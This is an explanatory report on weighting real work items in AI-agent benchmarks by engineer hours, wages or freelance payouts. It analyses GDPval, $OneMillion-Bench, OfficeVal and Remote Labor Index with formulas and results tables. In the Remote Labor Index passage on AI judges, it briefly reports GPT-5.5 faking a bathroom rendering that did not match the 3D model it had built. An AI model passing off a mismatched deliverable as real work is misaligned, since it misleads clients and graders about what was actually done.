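# Weighting Real Work Items by Engineer Time or Economic Value When Testing AI Agents

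## What does it mean to weight a work item, and why would anyone do it?

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, with a language model choosing each step. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, divides an agent into the model and a harness, the software around the model that feeds it information, runs its tools and applies its actions to files and applications. Evaluators test an agent on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the results. The headline result is usually the share of tasks the agent completed.

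An unweighted score treats every task alike, whether a person needs twenty minutes for it or two weeks. Weighting makes each task count in proportion to a measure such as the hours a person spent on it or the price a client paid. In AI development, the main reason to weight tasks is that people want to know how much of the work of building AI systems an agent could take over, and the tasks in that work vary greatly in size.

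### From short tasks to real work

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), an early benchmark for AI research work. It compared agents with 61 human experts on seven research-engineering problems. The experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and the agents worked under the same conditions. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are long out of date, but the results show that whether agents or people score higher can depend on how long they work.

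Real research engineering is also messier than the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues note that their problems are smaller in scope, with clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops. One of the seven is to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, contrasts that sort of exercise with coordinating five projects at once over a million lines of code, with no clear test of success or failure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues conclude in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that benchmark scores can show that automation of AI research is getting closer, but not how far off it is.

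METR has since moved towards longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models kept improving at work that a program can check but lagged on work that calls for judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the ones the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Benchmark coverage is a separate problem. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto 1,016 US occupations and finds that agent development leans heavily towards programming, while most human labour and economic value lie elsewhere.

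Some evaluations test AI agents on work that somebody needed done. A work item is one piece of that work that evaluators use as a test task, such as a ticket, a bug fix or a deliverable. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), for example, consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients.

Real work items vary widely in size, and some are enormous. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that freelancers reported an average of 29 hours per project on the Remote Labor Index, and one of the public projects, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, took 60. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 smaller items from real office requests in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*. The median item took a junior worker about two hours, and the longest took more than eight. When sizes vary this much, the share of items an agent completes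 can differ from the share of the work it completes.

### The weighted score

Give each item a weight w, the number that says how much it counts in the total, and let s be the agent's result on it: 1 for a solved item, 0 for a failure, or something in between where the benchmark gives partial credit. The weighted score is then

S = sum(w·s) / sum(w)

with both sums running over all the items. If every w is 1, this reduces to the equal-weight score, the plain share of items solved. So the equal-weight score is itself a weighting, in which a typo fix counts as much as a rewritten training pipeline.

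For example, an engineering team might have ten work items, of which eight took one hour each, one took 12 hours and one took 40, for a total of 60 hours. An agent that solves only the eight short items scores 80% with equal weights (8/10) but 13% when items are weighted by hours (8/60). An agent that solves only the 40-hour item scores 10% with equal weights and 67% when weighted by hours (40/60).

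Both figures are correct. The 80% is the chance that the first agent can solve an item drawn at random from the list, which helps a manager decide whether to send the next ticket to the agent. The 13% is the chance that an hour drawn at random from the team's work belongs to an item the agent can solve. Someone asking how much of the team's labour the agent could do needs the 13%.

A further argument for hours is that they depend less on how the team happens to cut up its work. Suppose the team had filed the 40-hour item as forty one-hour tickets, and the agent still failed all of them. Its equal-weight score would fall from 80% to 8/49, about 16%, though nothing about the agent or the work had changed. Its score by hours would stay at 13%. (In practice the agent would probably solve some of the forty, because cutting up a large job is part of what makes the job hard. Hours remove the bookkeeping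 effect of splitting and leave the real one.)

How far the two scores diverge depends on one thing only. Rearranging the formula gives

weighted score = equal-weight score + cov(w, s) / mean(w)

where cov(w, s) is the covariance between weight and result across the items, which is positive if the agent does better on heavy items and negative if it does worse. In the ten-item example the mean weight is 6 hours and the covariance is −4, so the correction is −4/6, or −67 percentage points, which takes 80% down to 13%. If success had nothing to do with size, the correction would be zero and nobody would need to collect the hours.

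Success usually does have something to do with size. Zhou and colleagues found that longer items got lower scores from people and models alike. They scored five models on their 100 office items, each with partial credit, and published the time-weighted and price-weighted results as plain sums. Dividing those sums by the benchmark's total hours (about 232) and total price (about $686) puts everything on the scale of the formula above:

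| | Equal weights | Weighted by hours | Weighted by price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human workers | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8% | 13.3% | 11.2% |

(The human row uses the best submission for each item. It is low because the scoring is strict: a file that fails any basic usability check gets zero.)

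Every model in the table scores lower when items are weighted by size, and the ranking changes too. GLM-5.2 ranks first with equal weights but fourth by hours. MiniMax M3 ranks last with equal weights, third by hours, and last again by price. Zhou and colleagues take these changes as proof that value weighting matters. That seems right in principle, but several of the gaps between models are well under one percentage point on 100 items, so it would be rash to choose a model based on them. The items are also office work, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but provides no direct evidence about AI research.

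### Three sources for the weight

The formula is indifferent to where w comes from. In practice evaluators draw it from one of three places.

The most direct weight is human labour time, the hours of active work a person needed for the item, excluding waiting time. It is meant to measure effort. The same hours can also be used as a scale of difficulty instead of a weight, as in METR's time horizon, which is the human task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time.

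The second source is the price somebody paid for the item, which is meant to measure willingness to pay. When nobody has paid for the item, evaluators use a price proxy, an estimate of its market price. Most of the prices in the table above are proxies. Zhou and colleagues had a credible price signal for only about a fifth of their items, and experts estimated the rest.

The third is an hours-times-wage value, which is meant to measure labour cost. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, values its tasks this way. The wage changes the score only when different items require people on different pay. If one wage applies to every item, it cancels out of the top and bottom of the formula, and the score is the same as when items are weighted by hours.

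These sources can give very different weights. Among the public Remote Labor Index projects, the most expensive was a set of interior-design renderings that took 22 hours, just over a third of the time spent on the earbuds. The gap is wider across benchmarks. Brand and Burnham report an average price of $600 for those freelance projects and $6.86 for the office items. If the two sets were pooled, the average freelance project would outweigh the average office item about 12 to 1 by hours and about 87 to 1 by price. Brand and Burnham add that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than $600.

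A weighted score is nearly impossible to interpret unless readers know how the weights were set. Xu and colleagues ask benchmark builders to state where their weights come from, how they normalised them, and whether the weights apply to whole items or to individual requirements within an item, since benchmarks differ on this.

### What the score is supposed to estimate

For AI development, the quantity of interest is the fraction of current human working hours that an agent could replace at acceptable quality. Epoch AI has proposed tracking the fraction of AI research tasks that AI automates, from a list of more than sixty. That would be a real improvement on extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, but it has the same flaw as the equal-weight score, because writing a summary memo and debugging a training cluster would each count once.

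A weighted score can overstate how much engineer time an agent replaces. OpenAI sorted the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents by how long a person would have needed, and reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. If an eight-hour item now takes a researcher two hours of steering and checking, the agent has freed six hours, but a weighted score that marks the item as solved credits the agent with eight. Brand and Burnham similarly argue that the items in benchmarks of this type are so self-contained that even very high scores would suggest people delegating and checking more, rather than an agent being able to do the whole job.

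This quantity is different from the speed-up of research, which is how much faster AI progress runs because of AI. Public discussion in late 2026 is mostly about the speed-up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the same question from inside the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its central estimate as roughly double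 the earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times.

The amount agents speed up a project can differ from what their share of the work would suggest. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of engineering and then 100 hours of waiting for training runs. An agent that instantly does half the engineering cuts the total from 200 hours to 150, a speed-up of 1.33 rather than 2. Agents could also speed up progress without replacing any of the hours people work now, by running hundreds of experiments that no one would have had time for. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep the overall pace of its research below what its measures of agent use and coding activity suggest. The least automatable tasks will take a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power also limits the pace.

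The value of a result can differ from both the hours spent on it and the price paid for it. Deciding which of several ideas to scale up might take a researcher an afternoon and determine whether the next three months of work are worth anything, yet weighting by hours counts that afternoon as a tenth of a 40-hour debugging job. This matters because people still do most of this kind of work. OpenAI reports that its staff set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Weighting by price can also understate value, because a client may agree to pay far less than the result turns out to be worth. Task weights of either kind, in the words of Xu and colleagues, "remain performance scores, not measures of economic return".

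Chan and colleagues propose separate measures for the extent of automation and the pace of progress. They would track automation by how researchers divide their working time. Their suggested measures of progress include the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. A weighted score on work items belongs with the measures of automation, as an early indicator of how many hours of researchers' work agents could take over.

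## How do benchmarks price tasks from hours and wages?

GDPval and *$OneMillion-Bench* value each work item by multiplying hours by wages, while OmegaUse-OfficeVal provides hours and price as separate weights. None of these benchmarks covers AI development, but an AI lab pricing its own tickets would face the same choices.

### GDPval: chosen by wages, scored by count

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selects up to five occupations with the highest total wages and includes only those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Total wages are the number of people employed times their average pay, so a large, modestly paid occupation can rank above a small, well-paid one. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

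Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on things they had produced at work. Experts estimated how long each task would take, and OpenAI multiplied the average estimate by the occupation's median hourly wage in US government statistics. A five-hour task in an occupation with a median wage of $40 an hour is worth $200.

The median task takes 4 hours and is worth $147, and the mean is 8.6 hours and $391. The longest task takes 605 hours, and the most valuable is worth $32,028.70. These are almost certainly the same task, because $32,028.70 divided by 605 hours is exactly $52.94 an hour. That task accounts for about 6% of the set's total dollar value.

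The hours behind these figures are less certain than they appear. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, Patwardhan and colleagues give a mean of 9.49 hours in their task statistics, which is 40% higher than the mean of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in their cost analysis. The cost analysis uses times that experts reported when they submitted their tasks and that reviewers then corrected. The 9.49-hour figure seems to be an average of several experts' ratings.

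None of this affects the headline score, which is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with a human expert's. OpenAI shows professionals from the relevant occupation a request and a set of unlabelled deliverables and asks which is best. All 220 tasks count equally, from the cheapest ($12.59) to the most expensive ($4,114.20). Each occupation supplies five tasks, however large its wage bill, so software developers, probably the closest of the 44 occupations to AI development, account for about 2% of the score.

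The dollar values also support the description of the tasks as economically valuable, and they provide the expert's cost for comparison with the model's.

A dollar-weighted GDPval score would probably have been lower than the headline score, at least for the models of 2025. Dollar weighting generally gives longer tasks more weight, and these models' win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Wages could have offset some of that if the models did better in well-paid occupations. Outsiders cannot easily check this because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the public release leaves out the hours and value of individual tasks.

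Scores on GDPval have risen fast. In the 2025 paper the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), in a conference poster also titled *GDPval*, put the top model at roughly 74%. The launch results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, were higher again:

| Model | GDPval wins or ties |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
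| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Stronger models have come out since. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, was still running GDPval tasks in September and found that GPT-6 Astra took about half as many steps per task as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A win means only that a grader preferred the model's file to one person's file, so 84.9% is not the share of the work that GPT-5.5 can do. A losing file can still be usable. Experts who reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". The prompts also include nearly all the context a worker would need. When OpenAI cut them to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to look in the reference files, GPT-5 did worse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a harder test, in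 which Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities, met its standard for employees.

### $OneMillion-Bench: the same hours at two prices

*$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the dollar values in its results. It has 400 questions in finance, law, healthcare, natural science and industry, half in English and half in Chinese. Two or three senior experts estimate how long each question would take, and its value is the mean estimate multiplied by an hourly wage. The wages for the English half come from US government statistics and industry pay reports, and those for the Chinese half come from official wage guidance for large cities. The benchmark is named for the total value of the English half, which is just over $1 million.

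In three of the five fields, the two halves have the same average hours, which makes the effect of the wage easy to see. The table converts yuan to dollars at Zhou and colleagues' rate of about 14.6 cents to the yuan.

| | Average hours | Value at Chinese wages | Value at US wages | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 22.9 | $640 | $8,189 | 12.8 |
| Industry | 24.5 | $562 | $2,854 | 5.1 |
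| Natural science | 22.4 | $393 | $1,907 | 4.9 |

(The Chinese half is not a translation of the English one, so "the same work" here means the same field and the same average hours.)

The ratio of US to Chinese wages varies by field, so the choice of wages affects a weighted score. A uniform fivefold difference would cancel out. At US wages, the average healthcare question is worth 4.3 natural science questions, and at Chinese wages it is worth 1.6. A model that passed every healthcare question and failed everything else would earn 32% of the money in the English half and 19% in the Chinese half, although healthcare makes up a fifth of the questions and nearly a fifth of the hours in both.

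Task prices also depend on whether the pay data include benefits. Yang and colleagues use some sources that report only wages and others that report total compensation, so they multiply the wage-only figures by 1.3 to allow for benefits. They base this on government data in which an average hour costs employers $33.02 in wages and $15.03 in benefits, and they note that benefits are 31% of the total. But the total, $48.05, is 1.46 times the wage, so tasks priced from wage-only sources come out about 11% too low compared with the others. GDPval uses the median wage with no allowance for benefits, and Patwardhan and colleagues say that this probably understates what their very experienced experts would cost.

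Pricing tasks can reveal differences between models with the same score. In the English half, without web search, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 55.0% on the experts' marking criteria, but Claude earned $439,200 and GPT-5.4 earned $330,900. Claude passed 73 of the 200 questions, scoring at least 70% on each, and GPT-5.4 passed 63. The earnings appear to count only passed questions. If so, about half of the $108,300 gap comes from Claude passing more questions, and the other half from the higher average price of the questions it passed.

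The weighting also has the opposite effect from the one in OfficeVal, where every model scored lower when bigger items counted for more. Claude passed 36.5% of the English questions but earned 43.6% of the money, and all eight top earners without search had a share of the money that was higher than their pass rate. Pay is a likely reason, since Yang and colleagues find that the strongest systems often do better in healthcare and law, which have the highest prices in the English half. A reader who saw only the dollar figure could mistake this for skill at large tasks, when it may partly be skill at the tasks of highly paid people.

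### OmegaUse-OfficeVal: timing people at work

Zhou and colleagues measured the hours instead of using expert estimates. They hired 20 office workers and had at least two of them complete each item without AI help. If a reviewer rejected the result, the worker revised it, and the revision time counted towards the total. If the slower worker took more than 1.3 times as long as the faster one, a third person also did the item. The human labour time is the mean of the two shortest valid times. For example, an item with times of 2, 2.5 and 3 hours gets 2.25 hours.

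This should produce better numbers than memory or guesswork, but it is biased towards fast work. The rule drops the slowest of three attempts, and the fastest quarter of workers each day earned 1.5 times their base salary.

A bigger problem is that reviewers decided when work was finished, and they could not check every detail. The benchmark's automatic marking was much stricter, and even the best human submissions got zero on 29% of the items. The hours therefore measure how long a junior worker takes to produce something a reviewer will accept. Doing everything the item asks for could take much longer, and the difference probably varies between items.

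Practitioners who had outsourced similar work provided real price signals for about a fifth of the items. For the rest, three experts each estimated a price. If the highest or lowest estimate was at least twice as far from the middle one as the other was, Zhou and colleagues dropped it and averaged the remaining two, so estimates of $4, $5 and $10 would give $4.50. The experts considered the occupation, the task's complexity and typical pay for such work, so for most items the price is an informal version of hours times wage, not separate evidence of what a client would pay.

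With s again for the result on an item, H for its human labour time and P for its price proxy, the three published scores are

plain score = sum(s)

time-weighted score = sum(H·s)

price-weighted score = sum(P·s)

Effort also affects s, because the marking scheme gives 1 point for a simple requirement, 3 for a medium one and 5 for a difficult one, based on how long a person would need to complete or repair it.

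On the plain score GLM-5.2 comes first, but Qwen3.7-Plus overtakes it on both weighted scores:

| | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.7-Plus | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain score | 17.91 | 17.51 | 100 |
| Time-weighted score | 30.13 hours | 34.73 hours | about 232 hours |
| Price-weighted score | $93.51 | $106.50 | about $686 |

As shares of the total hours, these are the 13.0% and 14.9% in the earlier table. The 100 items are too few to show that weighting by hours changes which model is best here, although it certainly can. GLM-5.2 leads on the plain score by 0.40 points out of 100, less than half the credit for a single item. Qwen3.7-Plus leads by 4.6 hours on the weighted score, but one item could produce that lead too. The longest item took people 8.35 hours, so if Qwen3.7-Plus got 55% on it and GLM-5.2 got zero, that would account for the whole gap. Zeros are common. Even Qwen3.7-Plus,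 which had the fewest of the five models, scored zero on 38% of the items. The evidence for GLM-5.2's drop to fourth place by hours is weaker still, because it is only 1.2 hours behind second place.

The price-weighted result points the same way but adds little evidence, because it reuses the same 100 scores with weights that probably correlate with the hours. The safest conclusion is that the two models are about equal, and that Qwen3.7-Plus may be slightly better on longer items.

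### What multiplying by a wage does to a score

All three benchmarks use the language of economic value, but a labour cost goes up whenever people are slow at the task.

Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to fix a data-loading bug because the team's tests are slow and badly documented. After someone improves the tests, a similar bug takes 10 hours. Multiplying hours by wage now gives half the value, though the fix is worth just as much to the team. The result also depends on who does the work. A fix is priced at $200 if a senior engineer does it in two hours at $100 an hour, but at $250 if a junior engineer takes ten hours at $25 an hour.

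In defence of the method, an employer who keeps paying for 20 hours of work presumably expects the work to be worth at least what it costs, so labour cost is a rough lower bound on value. If the aim is to estimate how much labour an agent could replace, the halving is correct, because only 10 hours of work remain once the tests are fixed.

The wage is harder to defend for that purpose. It turns a share of working hours into a share of the payroll, and pay varies far more than most readers of a score would guess. Dividing each benchmark's total value by its total hours gives the average price of an hour:

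| | Mean hours per item | Mean value per item | Value per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval, all 1,320 tasks | 8.6 | $391 | $45 |
| $OneMillion-Bench, English half | 25.5 | $5,042 | $198 |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 2.3 | $6.86 | $2.95 |

If these benchmarks were pooled by dollar value, an hour from the English half of $OneMillion-Bench would count as much as 67 hours from OfficeVal. Wages also change the weights within a single benchmark, though by less. Natural science, the field in $OneMillion-Bench most like research, makes up 20% of the English questions and 18% of the hours but only 8% of the dollar value. Weighting by hours alone would be better for estimating how many hours of AI development an agent could take over. Wages are relevant when estimating money, such as how much of a lab's salary bill the agent could save.

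### Should economic value decide which tasks go in?

Economic value also affects which occupations a benchmark covers. GDPval weights its tasks equally, but its 44 occupations were chosen partly by total wages, and any occupation outside them has a weight of zero.

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that choosing tasks by economic value tells a "replacement story", in which the agent stands in for the worker. They argue that benchmarks should also consider which parts of the job workers want to hand over. They used a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each duty in their occupation, and built 130 tasks in 35 occupations from the duties with high ratings. Reporters, for example, most wanted help with checking facts against source material. In the GDPval task that Li and colleagues use for comparison, the agent receives a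 ready-made packet of sources and must produce an edited article. In the JobBench task, it must cross-check several years of water-quality data and official guidance before assembling the story.

The best system on JobBench's main set, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 42.7%. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.7 won or tied 80.3% of comparisons, and GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%. JobBench gives credit for a group of criteria only if the agent meets every one of them, while GDPval counts a win or tie when a grader likes the agent's file at least as much as a person's. Because the scoring differs, the gap between the two sets of results should not be attributed to the choice of tasks.

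One reply to the objection is that Li and colleagues rely on economic value themselves. They kept occupations where workers' average desire for automation was above 3 on a five-point scale, then ranked them by total wages, using the same kind of government data as OpenAI. Filtering by what workers want before ranking by wages is reasonable for a benchmark meant to steer developers towards useful tools.

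A more basic reply is that what workers want to hand over is a separate question from what agents can do. An estimate of how much work agents could take over has to include any work they can do, even if people would rather keep it. A researcher who enjoys designing experiments still spends hours on it, and someone can measure whether an agent could replace those hours without recommending that it should. But a popular benchmark does influence what companies build, and Li and colleagues have a reasonable argument on that point.

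Their reporter example also shows that a task's price can leave out some of the work. If the fact-checking happens before the task begins, the price doesn't include those hours, and a model can do well on the priced work while the reporter still does the slow fact-checking. The same could happen with a bug ticket written after an engineer had already spent a day finding the cause.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP or O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay off most. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) names GDPval as an example of the mistake. The GDPx benchmark leaves out government and real estate, and includes chip design, software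 engineering, alignment research and AI's use in improving AI. When it launched in November 2026, the best model scored 12%.

This still selects work by economic value, using a forecast of AI revenue instead of today's payroll. But it includes work that GDPval barely covers. Far fewer people build AI systems than work as nurses or customer service representatives, so a ranking by total wages tends to leave out AI research, however important it is.

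## What does a freelance payout measure?

A freelance payout is the money a client paid someone to do a job. Weighting tasks by payout avoids the estimated hours and official wage tables that GDPval uses. But each payout is set by a bargain between one client and one worker, and depends only partly on the size of the job.

SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark, scores models by the payouts of the freelance software tasks they solve. The question in its title is whether models could earn $1 million this way. *Remote Labor Index* cites SWE-Lancer as a test of one kind of work, and itself covers many kinds, from animation to contract law. It also collects prices, but its headline score counts every project equally.

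### Where the projects and prices come from

To build the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit) and Scale AI (a data company) hired freelancers through ads in 43 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and bought samples of their past projects. They also found suitable work online and asked its makers for permission to use it. Each of the 240 projects in the final set has a written brief, any input files and the deliverable a person produced.

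The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, well below the averages of $632.60 and 28.9 hours. The most expensive cost $22,500.

The professionals reported either what they had earned or what they considered a fair price for redoing the work from scratch, so not all of these prices are payouts. If someone gave a range, the builders took the midpoint. Clients paid for most of the projects, so most of the prices probably reflect real payments, but the $143,991 total also includes some estimates. About 5% of the projects have no price.

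Dividing the average price by the average time gives about $22 an hour. According to their Upwork records, the freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 and worked an average of 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. The comparison is rough because the records include people whose projects the index's builders later dropped. Still, it suggests that the index contains better-paid work than these freelancers usually do, or that some of them remembered their prices as higher than they were.

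### Who decides whether an agent has earned the money?

Three trained evaluators, not the original client, compare the agent's files with the human deliverable and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the files as the commissioned work. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost every deliverable failed in the first round of tests. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94% of the time. The follow-up checks are better evidence. The builders re-examined every pass and reviewed 50 randomly chosen comparisons, in which they found no deliverable that evaluators had wrongly failed.

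Human judges are expensive, so the builders later tried an AI judge tuned to match human verdicts on older models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that the rendering didn't match it.

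### Four ways to score the same results

The index's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects that evaluators accept. This is an equal-weight score. Three other measures use money. With P for the human price of a project and s for the result (1 or 0), the first is

dollars earned = sum(P·s)

The dollar total is what people charged for the projects the agent completed, not money paid to the agent. Dividing it by the sum of all the project prices gives a standard weighted score.

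The second is autoflation, the fall in the cost of getting the whole set of projects done when a client can choose the cheaper of a person and a successful agent:

autoflation = 1 − sum(min(P, A)) / sum(P)

Here A is the cost of running the cheapest agent that completed the project, and it is infinite if every agent failed. The third is cost savings. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's official results page, defines this as the average percentage saved per project by using a particular agent, taken over all projects, with failures counted as zero.

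These can give very different answers. Suppose there are two projects, priced at $100 and $900, and the only agent completes the cheaper one at a cost of $10:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation rate | 1 of 2 projects | 50% |
| Share of dollars earned | $100 of $1,000 | 10% |
| Autoflation | 1 − ($10 + $900) / $1,000 | 9% |
| Cost savings | average of 90% and 0% | 45% |

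Cost savings are measured in money, but every project has equal weight, so failing the $900 project lowers the result no more than failing a $100 project would. Neither savings measure includes the time a client spends checking the agent's work.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

In the first results, from October 2025, agents completed almost nothing:

| | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 |
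| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every agent's share of the money is about half its automation rate or less, but this is weak evidence that agents could do only the cheap jobs. Manus's 2.5% rate is six projects out of 240, worth about $287 each, which is more than the median project. A few very expensive projects raise the overall average to $632.60, and six projects drawn at random would often average well below that too. GPT-5 earned more from four projects than Grok 4 did from five, but one mid-priced job would reverse their order.

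By mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the rise may come from a better test setup. The Center for AI Safety gave these agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, up from $30 in the original tests. Since half the projects cost $200 or less, spending the full $150 would save the client little on many of them.

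The latest figures, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, Hinchcliffe (2026) dates the release to November 9 and warns that the result does not mean 41.3% of the world's jobs will disappear.

Anthropic published only the automation rate, not the dollar value of the projects Fable 5.2 completed. If success didn't depend on price, that value would be roughly $59,000, or 41.3% of the total. The assumption is plausible because the Center for AI Safety found that mid-2026 models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, and longer projects usually cost more. The estimate would fall to about $50,000 if Fable 5.2 failed the $22,500 project and rise to about $73,000 if it completed it.

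### What goes into a payout?

A client and a freelancer can agree on any price between the least the freelancer would accept and the most the client would pay. Suppose a bug in an online shop is costing its owner $5,000 and a freelancer would fix it for $200. If they settle on $300, the payout shows only that the fix was worth at least $300 to the owner and that the freelancer would do it for $300 or less. The payout is a poor measure of the fix's value and may not be a good measure of the effort either.

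Effort does explain much of the variation in price. Across the projects in *Remote Labor Index* with both figures, the correlation between log price and log hours is 0.785, so hours account for about 62% (0.785²) of the variation in log price. The other 38% comes from differences in hourly pay and reporting errors. The 62% may be too high, since a professional asked for a fair price may simply multiply the hours by a usual rate.

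When the parties agree a fixed price in advance, what matters is the effort they expect. A freelancer who charges $30 an hour and expects a job to take ten hours might quote $300. If the data turn out to be a mess and the job takes 25 hours, the payout is still $300. The payout weight therefore records a forecast, while the agent has to deal with the job as it turned out. Competition can bias the forecast too. If five people bid and the client picks the cheapest, the winner may be the one who most underestimated the work. (Hourly contracts don't have this problem, because the final payment depends on the hours worked.)

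A client who offers $250 for a bug fix and gets no usable solution might raise the offer to $1,000. The item then counts four times as much when weighted by price, though the bug is the same. The new price may be a better measure of difficulty, because it reflects the failure of the first offer. But the first offer could also have failed because it was too low for the work or because the brief was confusing.

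Scarce skills also raise the price, but their effect may be shrinking. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of about 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, signs of skill such as education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. The freelancer's posted hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper workers. The study does not directly measure the premium for skill, because it is about hiring, but it suggests that a payout from 2026 may be a weaker indicator of skill than one from 2021.

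The worker's location can matter even more. A ten-hour data-cleaning script costs $150 from someone who charges $15 an hour and $600 from someone in a more expensive city who charges $60. Weighting by payout would count the second script four times as much as the first. A client with a large budget or a deadline tomorrow might also pay extra for the same ten hours. Urgency and budget affect what the client was willing to pay, so they belong in a score meant to measure that, but they add error to an estimate of how many hours an agent could take over.

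A high budget can also just mean a bigger job. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

Payouts also go out of date. The prices in the index are not adjusted for inflation, and most of the projects with known dates are from the five years before the index came out. The index's builders conclude that the prices probably understate what the work is worth now. But AI could be lowering that value. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business press, average earnings per contract in Upwork's generative-AI and creative work fell 13% in the year to early 2026. Upwork's managers also said that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, which covers more than half of the priced projects in the index.

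### A job for a stranger and a job inside a lab

To post a job publicly, a client has to be able to explain it to a stranger, hand over the necessary files and recognise a good result. *Remote Labor Index* narrows the selection further by excluding work that needs a team, conversations with the client or access to the client's live systems, and work whose results take time to show. It also excludes back-end development, because evaluators could not easily check it in a web browser. Upwork's AI and machine learning category is not on the list of categories in the final set.

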